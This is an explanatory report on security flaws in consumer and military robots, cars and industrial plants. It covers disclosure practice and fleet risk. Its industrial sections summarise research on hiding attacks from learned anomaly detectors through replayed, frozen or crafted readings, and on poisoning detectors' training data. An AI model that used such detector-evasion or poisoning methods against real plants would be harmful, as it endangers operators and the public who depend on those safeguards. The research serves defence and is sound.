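A consumer robot normally comes with a phone app and a cloud service, and all three exchange messages. Researchers study the app first, because it contains the maker's code for communicating with the robot. They record the messages, read the robot's firmware (its built-in software) if they can, and check which services respond without a login. If they have a second robot, they can test whether credentials taken from the first also work on it. Without that test, they can only infer that a weakness affects the whole fleet.

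Examining a commercial robot for security flaws takes skill, but not a large budget. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes splitting the price of a Unitree Go2 robot dog with another researcher and examining it for seven days in that researcher's home. They found at least two flaws that let an attacker run their own code on the robot. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, only wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a games controller. According to Lichtenberg (2026), he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, which then treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

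Such flaws give control because planners and motor controllers carry out any command that arrives with the right credentials. Some flaws also give root access, which is full control of the robot's computer and lets the attacker change the AI as well. For Unitree's G1 humanoid, Laflamme's list of possibilities includes replacing the on-board AI models, tampering with perception and turning off collision detection, none of which an attacker can do with a sticker on a wall. A collision check that runs on the compromised computer therefore can't replace a separate safety layer.

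### Unitree's G1 humanoid

In August 2026, Laflamme published two ways to get root access to the G1 EDU, a version of a humanoid that weighs about 40 kg and costs about $20,000. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the research took about three months.

One flaw was in the robot's chatbot service, which did not properly check the files it received. An attacker needed access to the robot's network to exploit this flaw. The attack did not involve the chatbot's language model, and the same mistake could occur in any program that accepts uploads.

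The other route started within Bluetooth range and needed no pairing. The robot gave out its secret key only in encrypted form, and only Unitree's cloud could decrypt it, but the cloud did so for any customer with an account, whether or not they owned that robot. A memory-handling error in the robot's software then gave the attacker root access. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classes the flaw as missing authentication and scores its severity at 7.7 out of 10.

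A compromised G1 could use the same method to compromise the next G1 in range. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room. It is unconfirmed whether the flaws affect Unitree's other models, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud in July, which stopped the published Bluetooth attack on every G1 but left the errors in the robot's firmware. When Laflamme published on 27 August, nobody had verified that any firmware version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) says that Unitree released a version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked it.

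### Shark vacuum cleaners

Each connected Shark vacuum carries a digital certificate that identifies it to the company's cloud service on Amazon Web Services (AWS). A researcher known as tokay0 found that one vacuum's certificate could be used to command others. A penetration tester quoted by Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, called this a classic failure of "authentication-versus-authorisation". The cloud verified which vacuum was connecting (authentication) but did not limit what that vacuum could do (authorisation).

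Tokay0 took control of a second vacuum. On models with the necessary hardware, an attacker could also get the live camera picture, the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He tested only two machines, both his own. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that 24 hours of monitoring one AWS region turned up 1,517,605 serial numbers, of which 673,816, or 44%, sent a response linked to the command feature. Those vacuums were probably open to the attack, but nobody hacked them. A certificate worked only within its own region, so one stolen certificate could not have reached every Shark vacuum.

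SharkNinja, the manufacturer, fixed the flaw on 20 July 2026 by changing its cloud settings, and owners didn't have to install anything. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) found no public evidence that criminals had exploited the flaw.

### Ghost Robotics' Vision 60

The Vision 60 is a four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), published in October, lists three flaws, including missing authentication and login details stored in the robot's app. INCIBE's second advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), published in July, lists three more: a missing login, weak control over who can join a session, and unprotected traffic between operator and robot. An attacker on the robot's network could watch its cameras, steer it, trigger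 its emergency stop or lock out the real operator.

According to both advisories, no solution had been reported. The company may have fixed the flaws for its customers without announcing it, but a buyer has no public information to rely on. The advisories also don't describe how the researchers tested the flaws, so the evidence is harder to judge than it is for the G1.

The severity scores are a poor guide to physical danger. The missing login scores 8.7, based on how easily an attacker could get in and what they could do to the robot's data and functions. The scoring system also has an optional field for harm to people. That field is "not defined" in the public record of the flaw, MITRE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), even though a stranger could walk the heavy robot into someone.

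### The Jeep takeover and Pwn2Own

In the best-known case, which did not involve AI, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network in 2015 while a journalist was driving it on a motorway. They got in through the entertainment system, which was connected to the network that carries commands to the transmission and brakes. They disabled the accelerator on the motorway and later, at low speed, the brakes. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and sent owners new software on USB sticks, and the phone company blocked the route the attack had used.

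This test provided stronger evidence than anything in the research on fooling perception, because it changed how a production car drove at full speed while running its own software. It was also reckless, because other people were using the road and hadn't agreed to take part. Testing on a closed track would have produced the same evidence.

Contests now provide a safer setting. At Pwn2Own Automotive, researchers attack real products in front of judges, and the organisers pass the flaws to the makers. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the organisers paid $1,047,000 in January 2026 for 76 different zero-days, which are flaws the maker did not yet know about. The year before, they paid $886,250 for 49 zero-days (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*, 2025). The rise is weak evidence that vehicles became less secure, because the 2026 contest had a new category for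 charging software.

VicOne's *Tesla and alpitronic named title sponsors for Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* lists the contest's six categories: Tesla, entertainment systems, two classes of electric-car charger, charging software and operating systems. None is specifically for fooling a car's perception. A win against an entertainment unit also doesn't mean that the contestant could reach the brakes. The Jeep's entertainment unit had a path to the brakes, but researchers have to establish separately whether a newer car has one.

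| Machine | Class of flaw | Attacker's position | What researchers tested | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Missing authentication, no ownership check, memory error | Bluetooth range | Spread between two robots | Cloud fixed in July; firmware fix reported in September |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | Cloud permissions too broad | Anywhere, with one vacuum's certificate | Two vacuums | Cloud fixed in July |
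| Vision 60, 2025 and 2026 | Missing login, stored credentials, unprotected traffic | Mostly on the robot's network or beside it | Not described in the advisories | None reported |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | Entertainment system reachable by phone network and connected to the controls | Anywhere on that network | One car at motorway speed | Recall and network block |

### When a fleet shares a flaw

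A flaw in shared software affects every machine that runs it, which makes it harder to cope with than a patch even if the average damage is the same. Suppose a company operates 1,000 delivery robots. In one case, each robot has an independent 1% chance per year of meeting a patch that stops it. In the other, there is a 1% chance per year that someone uses a shared flaw to stop all of them. The expected loss is identical:

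1,000 × 0.01 = 10 robots per year.

With patches, the company will lose about ten robots in a typical year, and more than 20 in fewer than one year in 500. It will lose all 1,000 in one year out of 100 with the shared flaw, and none in the other years. A hospital can send a porter to cover for one stalled robot, but it may have no plan for all of them stopping at once.

A flaw that spreads from robot to robot adds a further complication. Let *R* be the average number of new robots that each compromised robot goes on to compromise. If *R* is below 1, a single initial break-in leads on average to

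1 / (1 − *R*)

compromised robots in total, which is 2 for *R* = 0.5 and 10 for *R* = 0.9. Above 1, the attack can keep spreading until it runs out of robots within range. A G1 that is the only one in its building has an *R* of zero, while a warehouse with dozens could well exceed 1. Laflamme's test proved that the attack can pass between robots, but two robots in a room say nothing about *R* anywhere else.

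Different products may share the same code. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a Bluetooth flaw, made public in September 2025, that affected two of Unitree's robot dogs and two of its humanoids.

A shared cloud service helps defenders as well as attackers, because a fault in it can be fixed for every robot at once. SharkNinja repaired every affected vacuum with one such change, but a firmware fix has to be installed on each robot separately, and some owners never install updates.

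A fleet-wide flaw would suit a criminal working remotely. In 2018, researchers at the security firm IOActive demonstrated ransomware on two SoftBank robots, NAO and Pepper. It disrupted the robots' operation and disabled the factory reset, according to IOActive (2026). Yet there is no public sign that criminals exploited the Shark flaw, and the US government's entry in the Vision 60 record lists no known exploitation. This is probably because criminals still earn more from office computers, where the victims are richer and the methods are well practised. Difficulty can't be the main reason, since an amateur with a games controller reached thousands of vacuums by accident. Criminals' interest could change as more companies come to depend on robots. Attackers have already exploited missing logins in PLCs, where they are also common.

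### What a flaw database can show

The Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known robot flaws on 2 December 2026. It also covers drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 assessed | 79.1% |
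| Robot records open to network attack with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records with a confirmed fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records judged able to have serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

The 79.1% figure covers all 1,134 records, of which only 255 (22%) are specific to robots. Of the records outside that 79.1%, eight require an attacker to touch the hardware, and the other 229 presumably require one who already has some access to the machine's software.

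The fix rate is worse than the 90% that the group found for AI software. But the other 128 robot records only lack confirmed evidence of a fix, so some of those flaws may have been fixed. For example, the G1's September firmware may well be a working repair, but the researcher hasn't confirmed it. The 81 safety records reflect the group's own judgement of what could happen, and the group stresses that they aren't proven attacks.

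The bigger problem is that the number of flaws the database lists for a robot depends on how long researchers spent looking for them. Suppose two robots each contain 20 flaws, and each week of work uncovers 10% of those still hidden. If researchers spend ten weeks on the first robot, they will find 20 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 13 flaws. If they spend one week on the second, they will find two. The database will list more than six times as many flaws for the first robot, although the two were equally insecure to begin with. If the first robot's maker repairs the flaws that were found, that robot will end up safer than the second.

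Unitree probably made the first robot in this example. Its machines are cheap enough for individuals to buy, and new reports of flaws keep appearing. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another critical flaw in the Go2, published in October, with a severity of 9.4 and no known exploitation. Few people can buy a hospital delivery robot or a Vision 60 to take apart at home. When IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from several makers in 2017, it found nearly 50 flaws, about four per robot. That evidence is old, but it is a reason not to assume that a brand with no recorded flaws is safe.

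Money also affects what researchers look for. Unitree paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the one that needed access to the robot's network. Pwn2Own offered up to $60,000 for an attack on a vehicle operating system and $15,000 for one on the charging protocol, according to SecurityWeek. If remote attacks pay better, researchers will report more of them, which may account for some of the 79.1%.

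Vulnerability databases may omit cloud flaws entirely. Most are organised around CVE numbers, the public catalogue's identifiers for individual flaws. The Shark flaw, which reached hundreds of thousands of machines, had no number when tokay0 published, and he says the company questioned whether it deserved one. It could therefore be missing from a list that includes flaws found in only one model of robot dog.

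VicOne, the security firm that helped build the database, benefits when robots look insecure because it sells robot testing (The Robot Report, *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension*, 2026). Anyone can check the individual records, so this is no reason to distrust them. The group says in its profile on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking contests, that the security community has only begun to explore how robots can be hacked. The database is best used to find out which kinds of mistakes occur and whether a particular model has known flaws. It can't be used to work out what share of all robots are insecure or to rank manufacturers.

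### Disclosure, bounties and the law

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately, gives the maker time to repair it and then publishes. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an earlier catalogue, sets a deadline of 90 days. The argument for a deadline is that other people may find the same flaw, and owners can't protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. However, some repairs take longer, and publishing before the repair is ready helps attackers before it helps owners.

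The Shark case supports having a disclosure deadline. Tokay0 reported the flaw to SharkNinja on 1 March. The company acknowledged the report on 12 March, said in late April that it was under review, and in July promised a completion date that it then missed. It fixed the flaw 141 days after the report and within days of Tokay0 going public, although the fix needed only a change to its own cloud settings. Under a 90-day rule, Tokay0 would have published at the end of May.

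Unitree responded much better to the G1 report. It fixed the cloud service in about two months, and Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. He still published five days before the firmware release. This probably added little risk, because the cloud fix had already blocked his exact method, but he could have waited another week with almost no downside.

Publication has not led to any visible repair of the Vision 60. INCIBE issued the second advisory nine months after the first, and neither reports a fix. Perhaps a company that sells to armed forces worries less about bad press than one that sells vacuum cleaners. Publishing was still justified, because owners who know about the problem can keep the robot off shared networks, but the lack of a reported fix is a strong reason to leave out technical detail.

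Bounties are too small to pay for this work. Laflamme's reward was $5,000 according to Paganini and $6,700 according to Modern Robotics & A.I., for three months of research on a robot that costs $20,000. DJI paid more for the Romo flaw, $30,000, and Pwn2Own's average in 2026 was about $13,800 per flaw. Researchers who examine robots mostly do it out of curiosity, for their reputation or on an employer's time, so an expensive industrial robot that nobody finds exciting may go unexamined for years.

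*Legal protection* for security researchers is patchy. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, federal prosecutors in the United States are not supposed to bring charges under the main computer-crime law for good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. A separate exemption from copyright law lets researchers bypass software locks on devices they have lawfully acquired, including cars, but the government reconsiders it every three years. Some other countries offer much less protection. A manufacturer can reduce the uncertainty by promising in writing not to take legal action against people who follow its disclosure policy. Contests such as Pwn2Own give competitors explicit permission, but only for a few days a year.

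Good-faith security research mostly means testing your own machines, and the Shark research comes close to the limit. Tom's Hardware writes that the 673,816 vacuums "replied to a command probe", while Vacuum Wars says that tokay0 only observed them. If he sent them a message, even a harmless one, he acted on machines he didn't own. SharkNinja could have counted the vacuums from its own records.

A published report should give the class of flaw, the affected versions, the attacker's starting position, what the researcher tested and what owners can do. It should leave out working attack code, real keys and anything that identifies vulnerable machines, at least until most owners have the fix. According to it4sec's *Hack one Shark vacuum & control millions of them*, Tokay0 initially held back his full demonstration. Other specialists could still understand the flaw from his description.

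These rules are harder to apply to attacks on the AI itself. A manufacturer can fix a missing login by adding one, but to counter an adversarial patch it may need to retrain its model, and a slightly different patch may work on the new model. If the weakness is in a freely downloadable model, there may be no list of the companies that have built it into their robots. Publishing the method and success rates but withholding the patch itself is a reasonable compromise, although anyone with the model and enough computing time can make another patch.

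## Test-bed experiments on industrial plants

Researchers can buy a robot dog and take it apart, but a water company is unlikely to let them try to overflow its tanks. Conti, Donadel and Turrin (2021) write in *A Survey on Industrial Control System Testbeds and Datasets for Security Research* that recordings of attacks on working plants are scarce because an attack could damage the plant and companies are reluctant to share data that might reveal trade secrets or weaknesses. Researchers therefore build test beds with real pumps, water and PLCs, and attack those.

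### The SWaT plant and its recordings

The best-known test bed is Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. It produces about 19 litres of clean water a minute in six stages: raw-water storage, chemical dosing, ultrafiltration, chlorine removal with ultraviolet light, reverse osmosis and distribution. PLCs control the stages through 51 sensors and actuators. Most of the actuators are pumps and valves.

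The 2015 recording is the most studied of several that SWaT's operators have published, according to *DKD-KAN* (2026). They ran the plant normally for seven days, then staged 36 attacks over the next four, logging every signal once a second throughout. The attacks were intended to overflow or empty tanks, burst pipes or stop the filters. *DAICS* (2020) reports that they lasted between two minutes and nine hours and involved false sensor readings or reversed pumps and valves. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) points out that the attackers usually didn't hide the effects, so a good score on SWaT mostly reflects how well a detector catches unconcealed attacks.

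The same university runs WADI, a small water-distribution network with its own dataset covering 14 days of normal operation and 15 attacks. BATADAL, another common dataset, comes from a simulated town water network and contains 43 signals and 14 attacks.

### How a detector learns normal operation

Most researchers train their anomaly detectors only on the normal days, because recordings of attacks are rare. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that squeezes all the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild them. After training, it rebuilds normal readings accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. If *yᵢ* is one of *n* readings and *ŷᵢ* is the rebuilt value, the error is

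*ε* = (1/*n*) Σ (*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)²

and the alarm goes off when the average of *ε* over recent readings exceeds a threshold. This is the residual alarm again, with a neural network in place of the engineer's equations. It saves the work of modelling the plant by hand, but nobody can easily check which physical relations the network has learned.

Studies in this area often report two scores, recall and F1, which both run from 0 to 1. Recall is the share of attack time that the detector flags. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged time that belongs to an attack.

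### Hiding an attack from the detector

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) studied an attacker who has already disturbed the process and sits on the network between the PLCs and the SCADA server. The attacker falsifies the readings sent to the detector, while the PLCs still receive the true ones.

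The study compared three ways to evade the plant's detector. A replay attack sends readings from an earlier day. A white-box attacker, who has a copy of the detector, repeatedly adjusts the most suspicious reading until the error falls below the threshold. A black-box attacker records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and uses that to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones. This attacker never queries the plant's detector, since a query could set off the alarm.

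| What the attacker may do | Recall after replay | After white-box attack | After black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WADI (0.68 with no concealment): alter all 82 sensors | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| WADI: read all sensors, alter those on one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| WADI: read and alter only those on one PLC | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| BATADAL (0.60 with no concealment): alter all 43 signals | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
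| BATADAL: read all signals, alter those on one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| BATADAL: read and alter only those on one PLC | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

Limiting the attacker to one PLC helped the detector much more in some cases than in others. On WADI it barely hindered the white-box attacker, who could still get the same recall of 0.12 with four well-chosen sensors. The black-box attacker was hindered more, but only when it also could not read the rest of the plant. That second restriction does not affect replay or white-box attacks, because neither uses the relations between sensors.

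Replaying only some of the readings can make an attack easier to detect, because yesterday's tank level may not match today's flow. On the BATADAL dataset, many partial replays made the detector flag more of the attack than it did with no concealment. Erba and colleagues state this as a rule for attackers who control less than 95% of the signals, but their single-PLC results are exceptions.

The researchers also tried the attacks live on WADI. The detector caught four of five disturbances when they weren't concealed and none when they were. The test shows that the calculations are fast enough for a running plant. It doesn't show whether an attacker could break in, because the researchers simulated the interception and let the attacker alter the readings of every recorded sensor.

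Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, attacked a SWaT detector that predicts each reading from the previous ones. Their attacker knows the detector completely and can forecast the plant's behavior, apart from sensor noise. They counted 34 attacks in SWaT, merging two pairs that ran back to back. When the detector monitored 12 sensors, it caught 24 attacks, and the attacker could hide 23 of those by falsifying an average of 2.87 sensors. When it monitored 26 signals, including pumps and valves, it caught 29 attacks, and the attacker could hide 27 of those by falsifying an average of 3.74 signals.

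The attacker had to falsify more sensors to hide an attack that disturbed more of the plant. In the 12-sensor test, the attacker had to falsify 1.4 sensors on average if fewer than six had shown the anomaly, and 5.63 otherwise. When Zizzo and colleagues trained a new detector of the same design on the same data, the false readings still hid 18 of the 23 previously hidden attacks in the 12-sensor test, but only 15 of the 27 in the larger one.

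The attacker's position probably matters more than any of these numbers. Someone who tampers with the sensor itself sends the same false value to the PLC and the detector, so that value must both disturb the plant and look normal to the detector. Zizzo and colleagues cite an earlier study of this harder case that found no effective attack, even with full knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states.

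### Detectors that accept frozen readings

Erba and Tippenhauer tried something much cruder on four published detectors. During each attack, they replaced the readings with one unchanging value per sensor.

| Detector | Test data | Recall, no concealment | Recall, constant values | Recall, full replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASAD (Aoudi and colleagues) | SWaT, one sensor | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
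| Feng and colleagues | BATADAL, all signals | 0.47 | 0.0005 | 0.013 |
| Urbina and colleagues | BATADAL, one sensor | 0.28 | 0 | 0.005 |
| Chen and colleagues | Simulated SWaT, three sensors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Constant readings make little physical sense in a running plant, where a tank's level must change if more water flows in than out, so a person watching the screen would have a good chance of noticing them. The detector from Feng and colleagues uses rules mined from data, many of which apply only when something happens, such as a pump starting. If every reading is frozen, the data show no such events and no rule is broken. Freezing four of the 43 signals was enough to cut the detector's recall to 0.014.

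The detector from Chen and colleagues resisted constant values because it compares sensors with one another and with their own values 100 steps later. When Erba and Tippenhauer removed either comparison and retrained the detector, constant values fooled it too. This is good evidence that a detector needs both kinds of check, but the test used only three simulated sensors, so it doesn't show how well the design would work on a whole plant.

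The result for Feng and colleagues' detector also needs some caution, because Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild it without all its settings and couldn't reproduce its published performance on SWaT or WADI.

### Poisoning the training data

Pumps wear out and filters clog, so an attack detector trained last year may flag today's normal readings. Plants can retrain it on recent data, but an attacker can manipulate that data. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, studied an attacker who controls one sensor and shifts its readings slightly towards those of a planned attack. If the shift raises no alarm, the detector learns it as normal at the next retraining, and the attacker can then shift the readings further.

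The researchers tested seven attacks on SWaT that falsify tank levels. The simpler of their two methods for hiding attacks from the detector hid all seven when the detector examined two readings at a time, and six when it examined ten or more. The remaining attack had been easy to hide at the default alarm threshold, but after the researchers halved the threshold, the method failed to hide it in the longer sequences.

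Kravchik and colleagues had no access to the plant, so they simulated the attacks by altering recordings of its normal operation. They also assumed that the attacker knew the detector's internals and retraining schedule. In a working plant, the PLC would react to every false level, and the resulting changes in the real level might expose the attacker long before the poisoning was complete.

*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) used the same dataset but reached the opposite conclusion. It found that detectors strongly resisted poisoning and could not be poisoned into accepting a large anomaly without also raising false alarms on normal data. The disagreement suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the detector's settings and the size of the planned attack.

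Poisoned data can also enter through the historian's archive. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added attack records to supposedly normal SWaT training data, then tested 11 detectors. The detector that scored best on clean data, a neural network that examines sequences, fell from an F1 of 0.88 to 0.44 when they added 1%. Three detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.40. Principal component analysis, a simple linear method that trained in 1.5 seconds, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.045, even with 10% added.

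For a detector trained on all the normal records, 1% is about 46 minutes of readings. However, the added records came from the same staged attacks as the test records, sometimes from adjacent moments. The experiment therefore shows what happens when recordings of an attack get into the archive before someone repeats that attack. An attacker planning a new attack would first have to produce suitable records.

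Several plants may also train a shared detector, and one compromised plant could then poison it for all of them. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) notes that researchers had not studied coordinated poisoning within physical limits on SWaT, WADI or HAI, a third test bed that combines power generation and water treatment.

### Learned functions in the power grid

Grid operators use learned models to forecast demand, recognise voltage disturbances and detect intruders. Attacks on these models exploit patterns learned from data, unlike *Hc* false-data attacks, which exploit the grid's equations. The altered data must still obey electrical laws and communication protocols, or simpler checks may catch it.

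In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sánchez Collado (2026) examined how explanation tools help attackers. These tools show which inputs most influenced a model's output, which helps an engineer judge whether an alarm makes sense but also shows an attacker which inputs to change. Zizzo and colleagues' attacker had to calculate which sensor contributed most to an alarm before falsifying that sensor's readings. An explanation attached to the alarm could supply much the same information.

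In grid test beds, Sánchez Collado used explanations of models' decisions to evade intrusion detectors, poison models and copy them. The European Union's AI Act makes the problem more pressing because its transparency requirements encourage operators to produce explanations, which auditors and contractors may also receive. An attacker still needs a way to alter the model's inputs or training data, so explanations mainly make an existing intrusion more effective. Operators can keep using explanations but should protect them as carefully as the model.

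### Eighty-six false alarms a day

Suppose a detector checks a plant every second and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so operators can expect

86,400 × 0.001 = 86.4 false alarms a day,

or one every 17 minutes. If the plant suffers one real attack a year, they will have investigated about 31,500 false alarms for every real one. It would be hard to blame them for ignoring the next.

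Averaging a detector's errors over several readings reduces false alarms. In Erba and colleagues' live test, a detector that averaged its errors over five minutes still raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours without an attack, or about seven a day. Averaging over a longer period can reduce the number further, but it delays the response to a real attack.

With checks every second, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 0.0012% to produce one false alarm a day. If the errors followed a normal distribution, the operator could achieve this by raising the threshold from 3.3 to 4.4 standard deviations. For a level sensor with a standard deviation of 5 mm, an attacker could then falsify the reading by about 22 mm without crossing the threshold, a modest increase from 16 mm.

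In real plants, maintenance, worn sensors and slow changes in the process cause large errors without any attack, so the threshold may have to be much higher. Zizzo and colleagues found that many of SWaT's chemical sensors had drifted between the normal recording and the attack recording, so they left the chemical measurements out of their detector. This avoided many false alarms, but the detector did not monitor the water's chemistry, which an attacker might change to harm customers.

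False alarms also limit protection against poisoning, because a lower detection threshold makes poisoning harder but can cause more false alarms. Kravchik and colleagues could lower their threshold to a quarter of its default without any false alarms on the SWaT data. But those data cover eleven days at one test bed, with no change of season or major repair, so a working plant may not be able to set its threshold as low.

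### Flattering scores and familiar data

About 88% of SWaT's attack recording is normal operation, so software that never raised an alarm would be about 88% accurate. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reports 95% accuracy for a model trained with artificial attack samples. Those samples were made from the same attack recording used for the test, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model would detect unfamiliar attacks.

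*Point adjustment* can inflate scores much more. Under this rule, a detector that flags any moment of an attack gets credit for the whole attack. *Anomaly Detection for Multivariate Time Series on Large-scale Fluid Handling Plant* (2022) defends the rule by arguing that operators care whether the software catches an event, not how many times it flags it. That aim is sensible, but the rule also raises the scores of detectors that guess.

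A detector that flags 1% of seconds at random has a 99.8% chance of flagging at least one second of a ten-minute attack. If such attacks make up 12% of the recording, as attacks do in SWaT, point adjustment raises the detector's F1 from 0.02 to 0.96. In normal operation, the detector would falsely flag 864 seconds a day.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested newer scores on other datasets and found that random detectors couldn't reliably exploit any of them in a single run. Some scores became easy to exploit when a researcher could report the best of several attempts. With one score, the best of three random attempts reached 90% of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the data series.

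*Sherlock* (2025), which presents a power-grid dataset, recommends figures that would be more informative for operators: the number of attacks detected, the number of false alarms and the average time to detection. *INVARLLM* (2024) reports some of its results this way. Its detector caught 29 of SWaT's 36 attacks and 13 of WADI's 15, with no false alarms, not counting any that continued just after an attack.

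Better scoring can't make up for a narrow choice of data, and *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) finds that evaluations remain concentrated on a small set of public datasets. If many teams tune their detectors on the same 36 attacks in the SWaT dataset, the best score may partly reflect how closely a detector has been fitted to those attacks. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) generated more than 100,000 attack patterns from SWaT data. Many of these may be similar or harmless, but 36 is still a small sample of what an attacker could try.

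Most of the concealment experiments also start with the attacker already between the PLCs and the SCADA server. Getting through the company's defences to reach that position is the hardest part of a real attack. Fooling a learned detector from there is worth the effort only if the plant has one and the attacker needs time before anyone responds.

That calculation could change if a learned model controlled the process. In SWaT and WADI, conventional PLC programs run the pumps, and the detector only monitors the process. If a model set the chemical dose, a false input could change the water directly, and the attacker might not need access to the pumps.

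## Records of real attacks

Records of real attacks mostly describe how the attackers got into the network, a step that test-bed researchers usually skip. Once inside, the attackers rarely needed to fool a learned model, because they could command the equipment directly.

### Stuxnet, the Ukrainian grid and Triton

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The plant's control network had no internet connection, so the malware most likely arrived on USB sticks or contractors' laptops. It did damage only on a particular arrangement of Siemens PLCs. One version closed valves so that pressure built up inside the centrifuges, and a later version changed the speed of their motors. Ralph Langner, an engineer who spent three years analysing the code, found that the valve version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and played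 them back in a loop during the attack, so the operators' screens showed normal operation.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, according to outside analysts who worked from inspectors' reports. Some would have failed anyway because the design was unreliable. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has confirmed it.

In Ukraine, attackers emailed infected attachments to staff at regional electricity companies. Over several months they collected passwords, including some for remote access to the control networks. On 23 December 2015, they opened circuit breakers through the operators' own software and cut power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. Crews restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. A year later, malware that issued commands in the grid's protocols blacked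 out part of Kyiv for about an hour. US prosecutors blame both attacks on Russian military intelligence.

The Triton malware, found in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the safety controllers, which shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous. Intruders reached an engineer's workstation and used it to install code on the controllers. A physical key switch should have blocked changes to the controllers' programs, but someone had left it in the wrong position. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which exposed the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. Had the code worked, the intruders could have disabled the safety controllers before causing a dangerous fault, though it isn't known whether they planned to. In 2022, US prosecutors announced charges over the attack against an employee of a Russian government research institute.

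Of these attackers, only those behind Stuxnet are known to have replayed readings to hide the attack. In Ukraine, operators watched the cursor move across their screens as the intruders opened the breakers. The concealment methods in test-bed papers look unnecessary for an attack that lasts minutes. However, this comparison is biased because a well-concealed attack is less likely to be recorded.

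### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in freezing weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

Each wind or solar farm had a firewall with a remote login that was open to the internet and required only a password. Much of the equipment behind the firewall still had its factory-default login. The attackers disabled the controllers that connect the farms to the grid operator, so the operator lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but that losing all 30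 farms at once would not have destabilised the national grid.

At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to erase the company's computers. Their wiper, a program that destroys data, was already running on more than 100 machines when security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped it. They used a different wiper against the manufacturer. CERT Polska judged that a language model probably wrote one of this wiper's functions, because the code had an unusual style and nonsensical comments. The function was apparently meant to save time by overwriting only parts of each file, but it was slower than overwriting the whole file. AI contributed little to the attacks, and the attackers had a working wiper without it.

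Investigators later found another victim, a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers got into a mobile router at a wind farm, and from there into a private mobile network that the grid operator uses to reach remote equipment. Any device on this network could contact any other, and the attackers found a controller at the heating plant that still had its default password.

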